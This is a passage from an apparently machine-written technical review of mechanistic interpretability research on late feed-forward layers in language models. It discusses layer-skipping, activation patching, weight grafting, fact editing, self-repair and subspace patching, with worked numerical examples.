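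| Stage | Main change |
|---|---|
| Detokenization | Attention to nearby tokens joins pieces of words and names |
| Feature engineering | The model builds features from context but makes little progress towards the next word |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway, feed-forward neurons that promote particular words become common |
| Residual sharpening | In the last layers, neurons that suppress words outnumber those that promote them |

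Attention outputs are large relative to feed-forward outputs in early layers, and the balance shifts towards feed-forward outputs in later layers. Neurons that promote words are most common about 85% of the way through the network. We would expect roughly this order if attention gathers information and later feed-forward layers turn it into an answer.

"Ensembling" here means that many neurons each contribute separately to the prediction. To test this, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several promoting neurons did better than probes that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. Late feed-forward layers could therefore have a large combined effect without building on one another's results.

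The researchers warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that averages over many tokens can hide how a model handles a particular token. For example, factual recall relies on feed-forward layers during what they call the feature-engineering stage. A large output doesn't necessarily contain new information, so the growing size of late feed-forward outputs is weak evidence about their content.

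### Do later layers build on one another?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K. They skipped one block and measured how much the contribution of each later block changed:

    change in block l = |Δ_l − Δ_l'| / |Δ_l|

Skipping a block in the first half of the model changed what later blocks added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, though it affected the current prediction about as much. The blocks in the second half therefore appear to work mostly independently of each other.

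Skipping blocks in the second half of the model at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens. The effect is bound to shrink towards the last blocks, because few attention layers remain, but that doesn't explain why it starts to drop around the middle.

These results count against a strong reading of "progressively accumulate", in which each late layer builds on the one before it. They are consistent with a weaker reading, in which each late feed-forward layer separately uses information that attention gathered earlier. The experiment skipped attention and feed-forward layers together, so it doesn't show what either contributed on its own.

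Csordás and colleagues then asked whether harder problems use later layers. If e_l is the effect of block l on later computation, their depth score is

    d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The score did not rise for questions with more steps or for harder mathematics problems, with 20 examples at each level, although it should if extra steps of reasoning happen in deeper blocks. This result is hard to reconcile with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that intermediate results in Opus 4.5 appear in order at increasing depths, or with the chain of late feed-forward layers that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. An average over many positions could miss a short chain at the final token, and the studies also used different models.

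When Csordás and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch on mathematics, the models did learn to use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The lack of this pattern in Llama may therefore come more from its training than from its architecture.

Researchers also disagree about what extra depth is for. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the vectors in Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those in the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. Lombardo and colleagues instead divided Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models into three phases. Likely next tokens emerge in the first phase, the model narrows them down in the second, and in the third it puts the chosen token into a form the unembedding can read. Most of the extra layers in larger models went to the middle phase, while the other two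 stayed nearly constant in length.

In both accounts, refinement is a large part of late computation, but it can involve new content. Csordás and colleagues found that blocks in the second half tend to add vectors that point slightly along the existing stream, which they interpret as strengthening what is there. They acknowledge that this measure can miss new features that a block writes at the same time. Lombardo and colleagues found that updates were nearly at right angles to the stream in all three phases, so most of each update does not simply scale up the whole stream.

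### How much of the output has an effect?

A feed-forward layer can change its input substantially and still have a limited effect on what the next layer receives. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) examined this in several small language models, including BERT and the 117M-parameter GPT-2. Unlike the other language models here, BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides.

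A feed-forward layer's input combines contributions from several tokens, and the layer can strengthen some of these relative to others. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked tokens by their estimated contributions before and after the layer. On a scale where 0 means no change in ranking, the average change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The contributions that grew the most were often between parts of a word or phrase, such as "soap" and "opera".

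Much of this change then disappeared. In most layers, the vector that the residual connection carried past the feed-forward layer was more than twice as long as the layer's output. Adding an output half as long as that vector and at right angles to it would turn the vector by about 27 degrees, a modest change for one layer that could become large over several.

Normalisation weakened the effect further. Feed-forward outputs had unusually large values in a few coordinates, and the next normalisation tended to shrink those coordinates. When the researchers ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest normalisation weights, the average change in ranking fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. Most of the feed-forward layers' effect on the balance between tokens was therefore in coordinates that the next normalisation largely suppressed.

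Despite this cancellation, the model may still keep much of what its feed-forward layers write. The measure tracks how much each token contributes, so it might barely register a small vector that turns "France" into "Paris". The cancellation also differs between the two models. In BERT, normalisation changes the residual stream itself. In GPT-2, it changes only the copy that the next layer receives, so the full feed-forward output stays in the stream.

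## Does an effect in a feed-forward layer show that the content was made there?

Restoring a late feed-forward output can bring back a lost answer for several reasons. The layer may have computed something its input did not contain, passed on content that attention had just delivered, or amplified an answer that earlier layers had already written. Patching gives the same result in all of these cases, but the feed-forward layer made the content only in the first.

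Suppose the question is "Is there a dog?" Let p be 1 if attention has reported a dog in the picture, q be 1 if the question is about a dog, and a be 1 if an earlier layer has already written "yes". Three possible layers are:

    computes:   output = ReLU(p + q − 1)
    passes on:  output = p
    amplifies:  output = a

On the clean photograph, every value is 1 and each layer adds 1 to the score of "yes". Corrupting the photograph sets p and a to 0, and each layer adds nothing. When a researcher restores the saved output, each layer adds 1 again. The saved vector replaces whatever the layer would have calculated, so that calculation does not affect the result.

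Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, make the same objection to patching in general. Patching overwrites everything that had flowed into an activation, so it can't show whether a component extracts new information or passes on old information.

### Tests that could separate them

A researcher could replace the layer with the linear map that best approximates it across many inputs. For the computing layer, the best fit over the four combinations of p and q is 0.5p + 0.5q − 0.25. This gives 0.75 for the clean photograph and 0.25 for the corrupted one, so half the photograph's effect disappears. The other two layers are already linear, so replacing them leaves the effect unchanged.

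Another test would restore only what attention delivers to the layer and let the layer recompute. The amplifying layer would stay at 0 because the earlier answer would still be missing.

| Effect on "yes" | Computes | Passes on | Amplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the layer's output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use a linear imitation of the layer | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore only attention's delivery | 1 | 1 | 0 |

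The linear test would give less clear results on real layers, because it shows whether inputs interact, which is not quite the same as whether the output is new. The gated "again" neuron in OLMo-7B amplifies an existing prediction by multiplying two values it reads from its input, so a linear approximation would damage this effect even though the neuron adds nothing new. In GPT-2 Medium, the step from a country to its capital produces new content, but it is close to adding a fixed vector, so a linear approximation would preserve most of it.

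Patching single neurons would give more detail, especially if the neurons that matter respond to the picture and the question together. Researchers would also have to patch groups of neurons, since Yan and colleagues found that joint effects can differ from the sum of separate effects.

Researchers have run some of these tests on text. In their experiment with years, Niwa and colleagues restored part of what attention delivers, and studies of arithmetic have examined individual neurons. In vision-language models, Nikankin and colleagues identified important neurons but did not test whether each one combined the picture with the question. That test, the linear replacement and the attention-only restoration are still proposals for the late layers of those models.

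### Moving weights instead of activations

Nief and colleagues change weights instead of overwriting activations. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together, then copied selected fine-tuned weights into the original model, using them only at chosen tokens. The original model was not trained on these facts, so if it now outputs the right name, the copied weights must have supplied the missing information.

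They used about 1,000 sets of film facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five next tokens. Copying all the weights at the first actor's name and at the final token nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance. Copying them everywhere except those two places left performance near zero. In some cases, copying them at the final token alone was enough, so the model could retrieve a fact that earlier layers had not added to the name's representation.

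To separate attention from feed-forward layers, Nief and colleagues trained another model on sentences of the same form that named each pair of actors in only one order. Language models usually fail to learn the reverse order from such sentences. They then copied weights into this model from one trained on both orders. In Gemma and Llama 3, copying the feed-forward layers and attention's output matrix at the final token worked nearly as well as copying all the attention and feed-forward weights. The last quarter of the network accounted for most of the improvement. Leaving out the attention matrix made performance clearly worse.

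This is better evidence than patching provides that late feed-forward layers can supply content at the final position. It does not show that they do so alone, and the one-order model had at least seen the same pairs of names. The effect was also weaker when the researchers used Wikipedia articles to teach Gemma about twenty real films.

Ko and colleagues used the same idea when they copied weights for recognising fictional people, but they copied them at every token. So their experiment identifies which layers store what the model learned, but not at which tokens those layers act.

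### Does editing show where a fact is stored?

If a layer stores a fact, changing that layer should be a good way to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For each fact, the researchers measured how much restoring feed-forward outputs brought back the right answer. They then used ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, to change one feed-forward layer so that the model would give a false answer.

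At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. Across the nine layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate partly explains this. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more variation unexplained, yet tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points.

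They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers have written. They also defend tracing as a way to find where the model's vectors carry a fact, which is a different question from where an edit works best.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, argue more generally that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded where the edit was made. In one example, the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as training the whole model to behave differently.

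Ko and colleagues' attempt to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B forget certain people is a partial reply. They ranked feed-forward layers by their tracing effects and changed equally large sets:

| Layers changed | True facts about forgotten people | True facts about others |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effects | 50% | 77% |
| Middle effects | 66% | 72% |
| Smallest effects | 16% | 17% |

Changing the layers with the largest effects gave the best selective forgetting, while changing those with the smallest effects mostly damaged the model. These results come from a single run. They need not conflict with the GPT-J results, because Ko and colleagues ranked layers by their average effect over many people, while the GPT-J study tested whether differences between individual facts predicted success. Tracing may find a useful range of layers without showing which layer stores a particular fact.

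### Knowledge or word patterns

The knowledge neuron thesis holds that feed-forward weights store facts much as a lookup table does, and that changing a few neurons can change a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the thesis's methods to grammar. In BERT, one neuron was linked to "this" and "that" and another to "these" and "those". Grammar was about as localised as facts were, and in the same upper layers.

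Silencing the plural neuron made words such as "several" and "both" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which often comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to. Niu and colleagues argue that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Silencing the neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases.

ROME changed the targeted answer in over 96% of cases, but the change often didn't extend to related sentences. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". When the researchers edited the model to give Rome as Canada's capital, it still gave Ottawa as the capital in sentences that began with Ottawa. They also found that the division between early feed-forward layers and late attention disappeared in traces for grammar and in many traces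 for facts. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

The reversed sentences are a harsh test, because models often fail it after ordinary training too. Nief and colleagues relied on this weakness. The toothache example is more damaging, although an edit tied to the vector for "toothache" could miss "tooth pain" even if it changed the place where the model normally recalls the first fact. The small effect of silencing one neuron also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

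Part of the dispute is about what counts as "knowledge". A feed-forward layer that writes a word association still adds content to the residual stream. But Niu and colleagues' results show that a strong, localised effect can come from something much narrower than the fact a researcher had in mind.

### When later layers make up for a loss

Removing a component can be as hard to interpret as restoring one, because later layers may respond to the loss. In this invented example, a researcher removes an attention layer that adds 2 to the right answer's logit:

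| Contribution to the right answer | Intact | Attention layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Attention layer | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Late feed-forward layer | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The logit falls by only 0.6 because later layers make up for the other 1.4, or 70% of the loss. Of that 1.4, the later attention layer provides 0.6 by adding more of the answer, and the feed-forward layer provides 0.8 by suppressing the answer less.

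McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both responses in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output at the final position with outputs from other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, the later responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Late feed-forward layers often lowered the score of the model's top word. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that promoted that word, the feed-forward layers lowered its score less. When the researchers removed attention in layer 23, almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers. These layers respond to what attention delivers, but in this case they partly cancel it.

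This could also distort a restoration experiment. A late feed-forward output saved from a clean run may contain a correction that reduces an answer that is strong in that run. Inserting this output into a corrupted run would further weaken an already weak answer, which could give the layer a negative recovery rate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing head, was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components more than made up for the loss, and the right answer's score rose.

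A few neurons often did much of the repair in the last feed-forward layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest repairer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons doing the repair varied with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

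Some self-repair requires no response from a later attention or feed-forward layer. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, and the last normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the logits that remain:

    change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in head's contribution

S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the removal. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation makes up for more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. They recommend freezing the normalisation scale or using path patching.

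### Layers that correct each other

Later work found that layers also counteract one another in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring blocks added to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, which means that one block partly reversed the other. Blocks further apart did not generally oppose each other.

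Feed-forward layers seem to do most of the correction. Their outputs tended to oppose both the previous feed-forward output and the attention output just before them, while attention outputs tended to agree with one another. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one block's contribution, the next block opposed it more strongly, which is causal evidence that the second block responds to the first.

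The correction almost fully reversed some directions, while others grew by about half. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that one layer promotes several possibilities and the next removes the wrong ones. For example, at "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might promote "hundred", "thousand" and "million" before the next layer uses the context to keep "million".

If content can disappear one block after a feed-forward layer writes it, a strong reading at one layer doesn't show that the content is accumulating. This disappearance was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, so it is less of a problem for claims about the last layers. It was absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

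### Patching a single direction

Researchers sometimes patch one direction inside a layer instead of its whole output. If a and b are a layer's activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, patching from a into b gives

    patched = b + ((a − b) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the answer through a route the model normally doesn't use. For example, a feed-forward layer might have two hidden units. The first is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but it has no effect on the layer's output. The second would promote "Paris" if it were active, but it is 0 for both prompts. The activations are a = (2, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and b = (0, 0) for the Colosseum.

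Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 1). The unit that promotes "Paris" is now active, although it was inactive in both ordinary runs. The patch activated it using a difference between the runs that didn't affect the output. This can happen in many ways in a feed-forward layer, because with four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, at least three quarters of the directions among the hidden units have no effect on the layer's output.

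Makelov and colleagues give an example in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to matter little. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit can therefore create a new route to an answer in a layer that never stored the fact, which would help explain the GPT-J results.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for such illusions also rejects good explanations. They use the paper's own toy network, which copies a number x using three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and computes

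    output = 2 · (second unit) + (third unit)

The third unit carries the number. Patching it from a run with 5 into a run with 1 correctly changes the output to 5. Makelov and colleagues' test keeps only the part of the patched direction that can affect the output. With that part alone, the output rises to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test would count the right unit as an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard the phenomenon as a fact about the network's geometry, not an illusion.

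They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in the feed-forward layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead relied on how far the patches moved the logits.

The reply shows that their test can be too strict, but it doesn't remove the original worry. Patching the whole layer is a useful further check. In the Eiffel Tower example, this would do nothing, because the layer's output is the same for both prompts. In the copying network, it would give 5. The check can still miss a misleading direction if the layer carries the same information along another direction.

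This dispute does not affect Li and colleagues' photograph experiment, because they restored whole outputs. It matters more for claims about particular directions inside feed-forward layers. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem, which favours experiments such as the J-lens swap of "spider" for "ant".

### Other models and questions

Much of the direct evidence about late feed-forward layers and images comes from yes-or-no questions. V-SEAM and the study by Li and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP, which date from 2023 and have language models of about 7 billion parameters.

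Ko and colleagues' study of fictional people used open questions and included two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They selected feed-forward layers for unlearning by their effects at the image tokens, and most of these layers were in the first half of each network:

| Model | Layers in the network | Selected feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8 layers between 7 and 18 |
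| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 7 to 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 9 layers between 8 and 22 |

This differs from the late accumulation that Li and colleagues describe. However, recalling where someone lives may use different layers from checking whether a photograph contains a dog. Ko and colleagues also acknowledge that their models were all similar in size and design.

In text-only tests, Nief and colleagues found much stronger recall at the final token in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, which many of the earlier studies used. Those studies may therefore understate what late feed-forward layers do in newer models, although the models differ in too many ways to identify what causes the difference in recall.

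For models trained from scratch on images and text, most of the evidence is about attention. Serra and colleagues' experiments on Chameleon and Emu3 showed which tokens carry image information to the text, but not what late feed-forward layers do with that information. Chameleon's image and text vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so its feed-forward neurons may be less able than LLaVA's to reuse the same input patterns for both.

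Among studies of larger models, Csordás and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Gurnee and colleagues followed intermediate results through Claude Opus 4.5. Both used text, and neither separated late feed-forward layers from attention. In mixture-of-experts models, separating them would also require accounting for the router.
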